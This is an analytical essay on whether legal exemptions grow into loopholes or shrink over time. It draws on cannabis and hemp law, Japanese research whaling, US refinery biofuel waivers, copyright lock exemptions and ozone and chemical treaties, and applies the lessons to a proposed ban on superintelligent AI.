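The order of events fits the wedge claim. All 24 adult-use states passed a medical law first, on average about 11 years earlier. The gap ranged from three years in Massachusetts to 20 in California. Of the states with medical laws, 59 percent have also legalised adult use by the Marijuana Policy Project's count, and 62 percent by FSMB's.

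The share is much higher among states that passed medical laws early. The table groups the 40 states, including Georgia, that FSMB's individual entries mark as medical.

| Year of medical law | States | Later legalised adult use | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 8 | 7 | 16 years |
| 2001–2010 | 7 | 7 | 13 years |
| 2011–2015 | 10 | 8 | 8 years |
| 2016–2026 | 15 | 2 | 6 years |

Most of the laws in the last row are less than ten years old, so a supporter of the wedge claim could expect wider legalisation to follow in time. But the early states were more liberal on average, and many of the recent ones, such as Alabama and Mississippi, are among the most conservative in the country. The shrinking gap is also partly an illusion, because a state that passed its medical law in 2016 can't yet have waited 16 years.

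### Did medical laws cause legalisation?

Medical laws could come first without causing anything, simply because they are more popular. Gallup found that support for legalising cannabis rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 60 percent in 2016, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. It had reached 70 percent by 2023, according to Salehin and Pillai (2025), in *Influence of Socio-Ecological and Economic Correlates on Marijuana Legalization Policy*, while the Marijuana Policy Project puts support for medical cannabis at nearly 90 percent. Suppose that medical cannabis is always 20 points more popular, and that a state passes each law once support for it reaches a certain level. The medical law would then come first by

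20 / 1.7 ≈ 12 years

even if it changed nobody's mind. The true average is 11. The close match is partly luck, because the difference in popularity was larger in the 1990s and legislatures often lag behind voters. Still, a gap of about a decade is no proof that one law led to the other.

The dates also suggest that national factors contributed to adult-use legalisation. If adult-use legalisation followed each state's medical law after a similar delay, early adopters should have legalised adult use well before late ones. California passed its medical law 22 years before Missouri did, but legalised adult use only six years earlier. All 24 states with adult-use laws passed them between 2012 and 2023.

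Every state that legalised adult use already had a medical cannabis law, so researchers can't compare these states with ones that legalised adult use without a medical law. South Dakota came closest to being an exception. In November 2020, when it had no medical programme, its voters approved medical cannabis with 70 percent of the vote and adult use with 54 percent on the same day. The state's supreme court struck down the adult-use measure. By the time voters considered adult use again, the medical programme was running, and support fell to 47 percent in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. Adult use evidently didn't need an existing medical law to win a majority, and having one wasn't enough to keep that majority. The medical law may even have reduced support for adult use, since patients could already buy cannabis legally. However, this is only one state, and different people vote in different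 years.

Studies of public opinion also give the wedge claim limited support. In *How and why have attitudes about cannabis legalization changed so much?* (2019), Felson, Adamczyk and Thomas analysed decades of national survey data and found that Americans of nearly every religion, party and level of education had become more favourable. They also found that opinion didn't shift in neighbouring states when a state legalised cannabis. They attributed the national change partly to declining religious affiliation, less punitive views about crime, and changes in news coverage, as newspapers wrote less about cannabis as a crime problem and more about its medical use. The medical argument may therefore have changed minds even if medical cannabis laws had little effect.

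Khatapoush and Hallfors (2004), in *"Sending the Wrong Message"*, compared surveys of young Californians from before and after the state's 1996 vote. Some of their attitudes to cannabis changed, but they didn't use it more.

Salehin and Pillai scored each of the 50 states on how far it had legalised cannabis by 2018. The scores varied with household income, schooling, and young people's religious attendance and cannabis use. This fits the view that a state's character explains both kinds of law. But the data on young people come from 2018 and 2019, after most of the laws had passed, so teenage cannabis use could be a result of legalisation. The study also doesn't test whether a medical law makes an adult-use law more likely.

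Medical laws may still have played a smaller role. They showed campaigners that voters would change drug laws by ballot, and state officials that the federal government would mostly tolerate a regulated cannabis trade. They also let undecided voters see licensed shops in their own towns. Such effects would speed up a change already under way, and opinion surveys would probably miss them.

### States that stopped at medicine

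Hawaii has had a medical cannabis law since 2000 but still doesn't allow adult use. One reason may be that its citizens can't put a law on the ballot. In 2018 an analysis on PBS argued that ballot initiatives had driven the spread of legal cannabis, and that there would soon be no states left where they could be used to legalise it. Legislatures proved more willing to act than this implied, passing eight of the next 14 adult-use laws. New Hampshire, which also has no ballot initiatives, is still the only New England state that hasn't legalised adult use.

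Narrow medical laws didn't reliably prevent wider legalisation. New York and Minnesota created medical programmes in 2014 that didn't let patients smoke cannabis, and both states legalised adult use within nine years. Oklahoma's 2018 medical law has no list of qualifying conditions, and about a tenth of the population soon had patient cards. Yet 62 percent of its voters rejected adult use in 2023. A state's politics seem to have mattered more than how broad its medical exemption was, and Oklahoma's loose programme may have left few people with a reason to want full legalisation.

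### Opioids and cocaine

Other drugs have had medical exemptions for much longer without becoming legal for everyone. Kenworthy notes in *Marijuana legalization* that opium and heroin were once widely used in the United States. The Harrison Act of 1914 restricted opioids and cocaine but let doctors prescribe them. More than a century later, surgeons still use cocaine to numb the nose, but no state lets shops sell it for recreational use.

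The opioid exemption widened in practice. From the 1990s, drug companies persuaded doctors to prescribe opioids such as oxycodone for ordinary long-term pain, and addiction and overdose deaths rose. Prescriptions peaked at about 255 million in 2012 and had fallen to about 142 million by 2020, after officials and insurers tightened the rules. The wider prescribing did enormous harm, but it never led to a campaign to end the ban on recreational use.

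Opioid makers need FDA approval for each product and sell through pharmacies, so they profit from more prescriptions, not from legalisation. Cannabis shops can sell the same plant to patients and everyone else. Cannabis also has far more users who could vote for legalisation than cocaine does. About 52.5 million Americans used cannabis in 2021, according to Salehin and Pillai, roughly eleven times as many as used cocaine. A general-purpose AI model that a company sells to hospitals is more like cannabis than surgical cocaine in both respects.

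### How hemp became an intoxicant

Hemp is a clearer case of an exemption growing into a loophole. It is the same species as marijuana, and farmers grow it for fibre, seeds and a non-intoxicating compound called CBD. In 2018 Congress legalised hemp, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight.

Manufacturers found two ways to sell intoxicating products under this definition. The limit covered only delta-9 THC, so they could turn CBD into a similar compound, delta-8 THC, or sell hemp flower rich in THCA, which becomes delta-9 THC when someone smokes it. And because the limit was a percentage, a heavier product could contain more of the drug. A gummy weighing four grams could contain

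4,000 mg × 0.003 = 12 mg

of delta-9 THC, more than the 10 milligrams that Colorado counts as one serving of adult-use cannabis. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that delta-8 products from hemp fitted the law's plain wording, and that Congress would have to fix any loophole.

By late 2025 hemp-derived THC was a multibillion-dollar market with around 350,000 workers, according to Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products… But What Now?* (2026). Senator Mitch McConnell, who had championed the 2018 definition, said he had never meant to legalise intoxicating products and pushed to close the loophole. In November 2025 Congress changed the definition to count all forms of THC and limited finished products to 0.4 milligrams per container. A drink with 5 milligrams has 12.5 times that amount, according to STL.News' *Federal Hemp THC Restrictions Threaten Billions* (2026). An industry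 group estimates that about 95 percent of hemp cannabinoid products would become illegal, according to High Times' *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*.

The new definition was due to apply from 12 November 2026, but in September Congress delayed most of it until 11 December. The delay was part of a government funding bill, so the large majorities for that bill are weak evidence of support for hemp. The Senate's 61 to 32 vote to set aside an amendment that would have removed the delay is better evidence. The head of one hemp company welcomed the result but complained that it had taken "an army of lobbyists and tens of millions of dollars", according to Townhall's *Congress Votes to Hit Pause on Federal Hemp Ban* (2026).

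One part of the ban did start on time, on 12 November. It prohibits sellers from offering hemp products with cannabinoids that the plant can't produce naturally, according to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026). The FDA was supposed to publish a list of the natural cannabinoids by February, but it still hadn't done so in early September.

Later in November, Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to regulate hemp products instead of banning most of them, according to Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026). Angell (2026) reports in *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect* that the Trump administration was also working with lawmakers on an alternative. Unless Congress acts again by 11 December, most of the products that the 2018 definition made possible will become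 illegal under federal law.

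## Research and hardship exemptions in whaling, fuel and copyright law

Congress opened the hemp loophole with a loose definition and had to vote again to close it. Other exemptions have grown without a vote in any legislature. Japan gave its whalers permits to kill thousands of whales for research, a US agency excused more and more oil refineries from using biofuel, and American copyright officials kept adding to a list of digital locks that people may lawfully break. The whaling exemption grew mostly through relabelling, the refinery exemption through looser readings of the law, and the copyright exemption through new categories.

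### Whales for science

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling dates from 1946, when many countries hunted whales commercially. Its Article VIII lets any member government permit its citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Permit holders must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is lawful. The scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which runs the treaty, reviews each research plan but can't veto it.

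The research clause mattered little while commercial whaling was allowed. In the 31 years before the IWC's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985/86 season, Japan killed 840 whales under research permits, or about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. After the moratorium, it killed 8,715 minke whales under such permits in the Antarctic alone by about 2009, or roughly 400 a year. WWF campaigns against whaling, but Japan's own targets are of the same order.

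Japan had at first objected to the moratorium, which under the treaty's rules meant that it wasn't bound. It withdrew the objection under American pressure, as the Animal Welfare Institute recounts. The catch records in WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2007) show what happened next. In 1986/87 Japan killed 1,941 Antarctic minke whales under its objection. A season later it killed 273, and the category had changed to "scientific permit". The moratorium therefore did cut the hunt steeply, by about 86 percent, before the research programme began to grow. The Institute of Cetacean Research (ICR), which ran the programme, lists these yearly targets for the Antarctic:

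| Seasons | Minke whales | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| 1987/88–1994/95 | 330 | None |
| 1995/96–2004/05 | 440 | None |
| 2005/06–2013/14 | 935 | 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks |
| 2015/16–2018/19 | 333 | None |

Like Japan, Iceland issued research permits for whaling. It hadn't objected to the moratorium, and it killed about 90 whales a year under these permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Norway kept its objection and could continue whaling commercially, so it had less to gain from research permits.

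### The test in court

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over JARPA II, a whaling programme that had begun in 2005. The judges accepted that a government has discretion over its permits, but not that it can decide for itself whether the killing counts as research, as Lancaster University (2014) explains.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research at all, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable ways of achieving its stated aims, given that it killed whales. The court called this an objective standard, so nobody had to prove that Japanese officials were lying. A programme could fail even if its scientists were all sincere, or pass even if somebody made money from the meat.

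JARPA II passed the first part of the test because its activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research", as quoted in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*. It failed the second part by 12 votes to 4. Japan had more than doubled its minke target without a convincing scientific reason, and it had hardly examined whether it could learn the same things without killing whales. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists alternatives such as satellite tags and skin samples.

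The gap between targets and catches also hurt Japan's case. Japan had planned to kill 50 humpbacks a year and killed none. It also fell far short of its minke target but said its research was still on course, which suggested that the research had never needed so many whales. After killing about 3,600 minkes, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, based on data from nine whales.

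A regulator could put similar questions to a developer seeking a medical exemption from an AI ban. A company that wanted 10²⁵ operations for a protein model would have to explain why it needed over nine times as much computing as the largest version of ESM3. The test would work less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer could plausibly say that more computing improves nearly everything the model does, including its medical work.

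### After the ruling

Environmentalists greeted the judgment as a "win for science" (*The ICJ Whaling Case*). But the hunt had continued for the nearly four years since Australia filed its claim. The order covered only JARPA II, not a separate research hunt in the North Pacific, and it didn't rule out future permits (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*).

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then returned with a new programme and a target of 333. The new target was about a third of the old one, but it was more than the 251 minke whales Japan had killed in the last season before the ruling, when protest ships helped keep the catch down by disrupting the hunt. In October 2015 Japan told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, so other countries could no longer sue it over whaling on the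 basis Australia had used.

Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It gave up the Antarctic hunt at the same time. Japan stopped labelling commercial whaling as research because it no longer needed the exemption, so critics of the exemption had little reason to see the change as a success for the ban.

### Hardship at small refineries

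Under the US Renewable Fuel Standard, companies that make petrol and diesel must ensure that a set amount of renewable fuel, such as corn ethanol, goes into the fuel supply. A refinery that blends too little can buy credits from someone who has blended more. Congress exempted all small refineries through 2010. Since 2013, they have had to petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year for an exemption and show "disproportionate economic hardship". EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that they wrote no procedures for these petitions because they expected them to last a couple of years (*Renewable Fuel Standard*, 2022).

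A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, whoever owns it. Refineries owned by Chevron and Marathon Petroleum received exemptions this August, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*.

The table shows EPA's original decisions for 2013 to 2018, its August 2025 decisions for 2019 to 2024, and its August 2026 decisions for 2025.

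| Year the exemption covers | Granted, in full or in part | Refused or ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 7 |
| 2014 | 8 | 5 |
| 2015 | 7 | 7 |
| 2016 | 19 | 1 |
| 2017 | 35 | 1 |
| 2018 | 31 | 8 |
| 2019 | 29 | 0 |
| 2020 | 24 | 6 |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 |
| 2022 | 20 | 4 |
| 2023 | 21 | 5 |
| 2024 | 22 | 8 |
| 2025 | 29 | 5 |

The jump after 2015 came from a change in how officials measured hardship under an unchanged statute. The Department of Energy scores each refinery on whether the biofuel rule affects it more than others and whether the cost threatens its survival. In the early years, a refinery normally needed high scores on both to get any relief. In December 2015, a congressional report told the department to recommend a 50 percent exemption if either score was high enough. For 2018, EPA began giving refineries with only one high score a full exemption.

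Congress pushed for part of this through instructions in committee reports and explanatory statements, which don't amend the law. EPA decided on its own to go from half to full relief. More refineries then applied, and GAO's figures imply that petitions rose from 14 for 2015 to 42 for 2018. Some people in the industry told GAO that the generous decisions for 2016 had encouraged the later applications.

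EPA published no data on small-refinery exemption petitions until late 2018, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Biofuel groups call GAO report on SREs shoddy, obsolete*. Opponents couldn't see what was happening, so they could do little about it.

### Courts and a change of government

Biofuel producers sued, and in January 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that only refineries with an unbroken run of exemptions could have one extended. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2021. The appeals court had also said that the hardship must come from the biofuel rule itself, and the Biden administration's EPA relied on this to refuse almost everyone. In 2022 it denied 105 petitions, arguing that refineries recover the cost of credits by charging more for fuel. It also reversed the 31 exemptions it had granted for 2018, but GAO notes that it didn't make those refineries comply retroactively.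 Voegele (2022), in *EPA*, reported that by August 2022 only 121 of the 346 petitions filed for 2011 to 2021 had been approved.

In 2024 another appeals court threw out the 2022 denials. It held that EPA hadn't shown that each small refinery recovered its costs, and that the biofuel rule didn't have to be the only cause of a refinery's hardship. The Trump administration's EPA then cleared the backlog. In *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025), it ruled on 175 petitions at once and granted 140, more than half of them as 50 percent exemptions. It approved 17 of 22 more petitions in two smaller batches, reported in EPA (2025) and EPA (2026). Including 29 exemptions for 2025, the agency granted 186 in just over a year.

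Some of this may be a correction. GAO found that small refineries had paid more for credits, on average, than large ones. It also found that the Energy Department's 2011 study, the basis of the scores, had no comparison group of larger refineries, so it could not show that the hardship was disproportionate. EPA still thinks refineries generally pass their costs on to drivers. But it says it lacks the local price data to check this for each refinery, so it gives applicants the benefit of the doubt and relies on scores that assume they pass on nothing. EPA concedes in *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) that this probably overstates the cost.

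The exemptions for 2016 to 2018 look more like creep. EPA granted 91 percent of the petitions it decided on their merits for those years, up from 56 percent for the three years before. It also gave full exemptions for partial hardship, which is hard to see as a correction. EPA now grants half an exemption in such cases, which is stricter.

The exemptions for 2025 covered 1.76 billion credits, while EPA had forecast 990 million. In October 2026 it proposed making other refiners cover the difference, either over 2026 and 2027 or entirely in 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026). Comments are due by 4 December, and AgWired's *EPA Holds Virtual Hearing on Proposed SRE Reallocation* (2026) covered a public hearing last month. The American Petroleum Institute opposes shifting the burden to its other members, so part of the oil industry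 now has a reason to want fewer exemptions. A superintelligence ban couldn't be repaired this way, because other developers can't make up for one developer's dangerous training run by training less themselves.

### Digital locks

In 1998 Congress banned people from breaking the digital locks that control access to films, books and software. It worried that the ban would also stop lawful uses, such as showing a film clip in a lecture, so it told officials to consider exemptions every three years. The Librarian of Congress grants them on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Each exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

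The first list, in 2000, had two classes of exempt activity. Later lists had six in 2006, five in 2012, ten in 2015, fourteen in 2018 and about twenty since 2021. These counts are a rough measure, because officials sometimes merge or split classes.

For most of this time, an exemption's supporters had to prove their case from scratch every three years, even if nothing had changed, so an exemption could end while people still wanted it. In 2012 the Librarian stopped letting owners unlock newly bought mobile phones for use on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress passed a law to restore the exemption.

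The Copyright Office changed the procedure for renewing exemptions in the 2018 round. An applicant now files a short form declaring that the need continues and that the facts and law haven't changed in any important way. Unless an opponent produces evidence to the contrary, the office recommends renewal on the old record. Almost every renewal request since then has succeeded. Exemptions still have an expiry date, but they now usually continue if someone asks to renew them and nobody objects. The change avoided much repeated argument about uses that hardly anyone opposed, and gave teachers, repairers and researchers more time to ask for new classes of exemption.

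New classes and extensions of old ones still have to go through the full procedure, and officials do refuse them. In 2024 they rejected a proposal to let researchers bypass the controls on generative AI models to test the models for bias and other harmful behaviour, finding that the ban on breaking locks wasn't the main obstacle to the research.

Most of this growth looks like correction. The 1998 ban was meant to protect copyrighted works from piracy, but manufacturers later put locked software into tractors, phones and medical implants. The ban then covered farmers repairing tractors and patients reading data from their own implants, even though they weren't pirating anything. Officials needed more exemptions to keep the ban near its original purpose. Film studios and software companies have argued that some exemptions make piracy easier, and an exemption that did so on a large scale would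 be creep. But the exemptions generally let people break a lock without letting anyone sell them the tools to do it, which keeps their effect small.

A growing list of exemptions from an AI ban might likewise mean that its computing limit had begun to catch ordinary hospital software.

### Who decided, and who could object

| | Research whaling | Small refineries | Digital locks |
|---|---|---|---|
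| Who grants the exemption | The whalers' own government | EPA, after consulting the Energy Department | The Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice |
| Who has to prove the case | Nobody before the hunt; in court, Japan had to justify its design | The refinery, though gaps in the evidence now favour it | The applicant for a new class; in effect the opponent at renewal |
| Who can object | IWC scientists, without a veto; another state, if the court has jurisdiction | Biofuel producers and other refiners, mostly in court afterwards | Anyone, in public, before the decision |

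Japan's research whaling had the weakest check, because the government that issued the permits also wanted the hunt to go ahead. A treaty against superintelligence would repeat this mistake if each country could license its own medical models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by giving the decision to an international body, though countries could still leave the treaty, as Japan left the whaling convention.

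EPA was more independent of the refineries, but its reading of "hardship" still changed with Congress's instructions, court rulings and the party in the White House. The new department in the Sanders–Casar bill would be open to the same pressures, and its approvals would be harder to undo once a developer had trained the model.

The copyright procedure gave objectors the best chance, yet its list of exemptions still grew tenfold. Opponents could read the evidence and answer it before officials decided, which makes it easier to believe that the new classes were mostly harmless. Refineries, by contrast, can claim confidentiality for the financial details in their petitions, and EPA leaves those parts of its reasoning out of its published decisions. AI developers would have a similar claim to secrecy over training data and model designs. A patient group would learn at once that a regulator had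 refused a medical model, but people worried about superintelligence might not learn what was in a successful application until the model was finished.

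## Exemptions that shrank

The strongest evidence that exemptions don't have to grow comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It put time limits on its main exemptions, and two large ones shrank to nothing. One let drug companies use CFCs in asthma inhalers, and the other let farmers fumigate soil with methyl bromide. Exemptions from the American ban on breaking digital locks also expire, every three years, but the list has grown tenfold.

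### How the Montreal Protocol grants exemptions

In 1996, developed countries stopped most production and imports of CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans. The treaty's members had already agreed on a test for exceptions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", and has no feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import the chemical only if it has taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and existing stocks can't meet the need.

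A government has to nominate each use months before the members' yearly meeting. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts, checks whether substitutes exist and recommends a quantity. It also considers which approved uses no longer qualify. The members then decide how many tonnes to approve for a particular year. If the government doesn't ask again, the exemption ends.

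The experts publish their outside interests. Ian Porter, who co-chairs the methyl bromide committee, declares in the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC members* that he has led research into alternatives to the chemical. A strawberry grower might suspect him of favouring those alternatives, but the connection is at least public.

The table shows the tonnes that members approved. The CFC figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*, and the methyl bromide figures up to 2023 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

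| Year | CFCs, all essential uses | Methyl bromide, critical uses | Of which United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | Not yet banned | – |
| 1999 | 9,882 | Not yet banned | – |
| 2002 | 7,134 | Not yet banned | – |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 937 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 1,263 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 532 | 484 | 442 |
| 2017 | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

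### CFCs in asthma inhalers

CFCs propelled medicine from inhalers into patients' lungs. When the ban began, drug companies had no CFC-free replacement for hundreds of millions of patients, according to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*. In 1998, manufacturers worldwide were using about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603*, 1998). By 2013, annual use had fallen to about 300 tonnes, according to an industry article, *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols* (2015).

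The decline was uneven. Approvals rose by 14 percent between 2001 and 2004, then fell by more than half in a year. They jumped from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010 because developing countries reached their own deadline for ending CFC use in 2010 and their inhaler makers needed exemptions for the first time, not because members had relaxed the test. The Ozone Secretariat records that China received the last inhaler exemption, of 182.61 tonnes for 2015.

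The companies that used the exemption also developed the replacements. edie's *Commission proposes strategy to phase out CFC inhalers* names 3M, Glaxo Wellcome and Boehringer Ingelheim. They could sell the new inhalers under patent, so they had less reason to defend the old ones. In the United States, the switch took cheap generic inhalers off the market, and some patients had to buy more expensive brands.

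The panel refused very little. For 2005, governments asked for 3,269.75 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers and received 3,268, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*. The 1.75-tonne difference was Hungary's request, which the panel couldn't recommend because it looked like a single company's request and lacked full information. Exemptions shrank mostly because governments asked for less. The European Community cut its request from 2,043 tonnes for 2004 to 1,030 for 2005.

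New inhalers might therefore have replaced the old ones even without any test. But members also refused, in a decision that the Ozone Secretariat quotes, to authorise more CFCs for any developed country that hadn't submitted a plan to phase out CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common asthma drug.

The new inhalers used HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, so manufacturers are now replacing these too. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the first inhaler with a less warming propellant has gone on sale in Britain.

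### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills pests, weeds and diseases in soil before planting. Developed countries were due to stop producing and importing it in 2005, and developing countries in 2015. The test for exemptions was looser than the one for CFCs, which required an inhaler maker to show a need connected with health, safety or the functioning of society. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a government seeking an exemption for methyl bromide had to find that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. One early American exemption covered turf for golf courses.

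American growers lobbied hard to keep methyl bromide. The California Strawberry Commission represented about 600 growers, shippers and processors, and its head, Rodger Wasson, testified at the House Agriculture Committee's hearing *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption* (2005). In *California Strawberry Commission goes to bat for methyl bromide*, the trade paper The Produce News credited lobbying by the commission and others with preventing a complete phase-out. The commission had also spent more than $8 million since 1992 on research into alternatives.

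Sixteen countries had asked for exemptions for 2005, and treaty members called an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to deal with the requests. The Pesticide Action Network, which opposed them, calculated that the United States accounted for almost 70 percent of the total. *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey, 2006) reports that some members also resisted the American requests.

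The United States got 9,553 of the 10,754 tonnes it eventually nominated for 2005. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the whole exemption. An environmental group complained in NRDC's *Final Days* that allowing new production on top of these stocks broke the rule that stocks be used first. The panel accepts that private owners might not make their stocks available to growers who need them, but this was a weak point in the test.

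The exemption nevertheless shrank every year. For 2007 the American government asked for 29 percent of the amount the country used in 1991. The members authorised 26.4 percent, and EPA then allowed 24.4 percent, according to a government announcement on SeedQuest. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) found that Californian strawberry yields, acreage, exports and revenues all rose as use of the chemical fell, although growers had predicted serious losses. They might have done even better if they had kept using as much of it.

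They also lacked a perfect substitute. The leading candidate, methyl iodide, left the American market in March 2012. California's agriculture and environment agencies warned that soil diseases were spreading where growers used other fumigants, and that growers had to return to methyl bromide after about three years (CDFA and CalEPA, 2012). The American exemption still fell from 562 tonnes for 2013 to 442 for 2014, and to zero by 2017.

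The last exemption allowed 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for Canadian strawberry plants in 2025. Canada promised not to ask again, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, and cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting (*Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025)). No country requested an exemption in 2026.

The growers' lobbying therefore slowed the decline by a long time but didn't stop it. Between 2005 and 2016 the members approved about 41,900 tonnes for the United States, equal to about 20 months of the country's use at its 1991 rate. The figures may make the decline look faster than it was, because some users were drawing on old stocks. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel thinks roughly 1,000 tonnes may remain in stocks that nobody has to report.

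### The same gas without a yearly limit

Exporters and customs authorities also use methyl bromide to kill pests in timber, grain and other goods. The treaty exempts this use without a cap or expiry date and requires no yearly request. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that this use consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the amount members approved for critical uses that year.

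Exporters already have several safer substitutes for fumigation before shipment that work at least as well, which suggests that the lack of a yearly review matters. The comparison is imperfect, though, because importing countries may insist on fumigation to keep out a dangerous pest, and some quarantine uses may have no good substitute for a long time.

There are also signs of relabelling. The panel says many countries confuse quarantine with ordinary pre-shipment treatment, and recent surveys found methyl bromide in sectors where its use was neither approved nor exempt. Sellers have an obvious reason to relabel a chemical when one use needs permission every year and another doesn't.

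### Exemptions that close for good

Under the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lived toxic chemicals, a state that wants to keep using a banned chemical for a listed purpose enters its name in a public register. The entry normally expires after five years. If the state wants more time, it has to explain why it still needs the chemical, and the other members decide whether to extend the exemption.

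Once no state is registered for an exemption, no state can register for it again. By 2009 this rule had closed the exemptions for several old pesticides, including chlordane and mirex. Few countries still wanted these pesticides, so the closures are weak evidence that the rule made anyone stop using them. The rule's main effect is to keep a company from reviving an exemption years later by finding one friendly government.

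The convention is more lenient about some uses. Countries may keep spraying DDT against mosquitoes that carry malaria, and this exemption doesn't expire after the usual five years. Members regularly review whether DDT is still needed, and some still say that other insecticides don't protect people well enough.

### PFAS: a list still under negotiation

The European Union is now deciding how to write exemptions into a much larger chemical ban, this time on PFAS. These are a group of more than 10,000 long-lasting substances found in products from frying pans to heart implants. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting all PFAS. According to LexBlog, they offered either a complete ban after 18 months or one with temporary exemptions for particular sectors.

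Officials received more than 5,600 comments on the proposal. The five countries revised it in August 2025 and assessed eight more sectors, according to Jones Day's *ECHA Publishes Updated PFAS REACH Restriction Proposal* (2025). Quigley and Swami report in *Euro(re)vision* (2025) that the new version also expanded the exemptions. In *PFAS restriction proposal* (2025), the campaign group ChemSec criticised the changes, while a German industry federation complained in *PFAS* (2025) that the exemptions were still too specific.

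On 19 November 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's economic committee adopted its final opinion, which supports the PFAS ban with exemptions. The committee hasn't assessed the eight added sectors in detail, which include military uses, machinery and additional medical applications. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that the committee wants to exempt every use in those sectors until officials can evaluate them. Companies in those sectors would therefore get exemptions before proving that they needed them.

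The European Commission must now draft the law, and member states will vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) puts the legislation in early 2027, but National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026) put the final regulation in 2029 or 2030. Most exemptions would end 13.5 years after that, in the early 2040s.

The longer list shows that firms can win exemptions before a law passes as well as afterwards. It isn't exemption creep, since no ban exists yet. The better test for creep will come when the first exemptions are about to expire and companies that have invested for 13 years ask for more time.

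### Why some exemptions shrink

An exemption shrinks when officials refuse requests or when users stop making them. Suppose a company gains g dollars a year by using the exempt product instead of the best lawful substitute. An application costs a dollars, has a chance q of success and, if it succeeds, lasts n years. The company has a financial reason to apply as long as

q × g × n > a

A hypothetical grower would gain $40,000 a year from using a banned fumigant, has a 60 percent chance of approval and would spend $30,000 on the application. If approval lasts one year, the expected gain is $24,000, less than the cost of applying, so the grower doesn't apply. A ten-year approval raises the expected gain to $240,000, so the grower applies.

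A better substitute lowers g, and an early expiry date keeps n small. Requiring proof makes applying more burdensome, while independent judges make weak applications less likely to succeed. A company that sells the substitute can also lower q by showing officials that its product works. These five conditions should help an exemption shrink, but the historical cases support some better than others.

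A substitute seems to help shrink an exemption only if somebody makes users switch or they profit from switching. The inhaler exemption ended only after drug companies had developed CFC-free inhalers. But pre-shipment fumigation continues despite good substitutes, and Japan kept killing whales for research even though it could have learned much of the same information without killing them.

**Someone profits from the substitute.** The inhaler makers did. Arysta LifeScience hoped to do the same by selling strawberry growers methyl iodide, a substitute for methyl bromide. Growers could have used three million pounds of it a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Drops Plan to Approve Pesticide*. The methyl bromide exemption kept shrinking even though Arysta's product failed, so a wealthy seller is probably useful but not essential.

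**The exemption expires.** Critical uses of methyl bromide needed yearly approval and disappeared, while quarantine uses needed none and continued. American refineries also have to apply for exemptions every year, but officials granted more when the hardship test became easier to pass.

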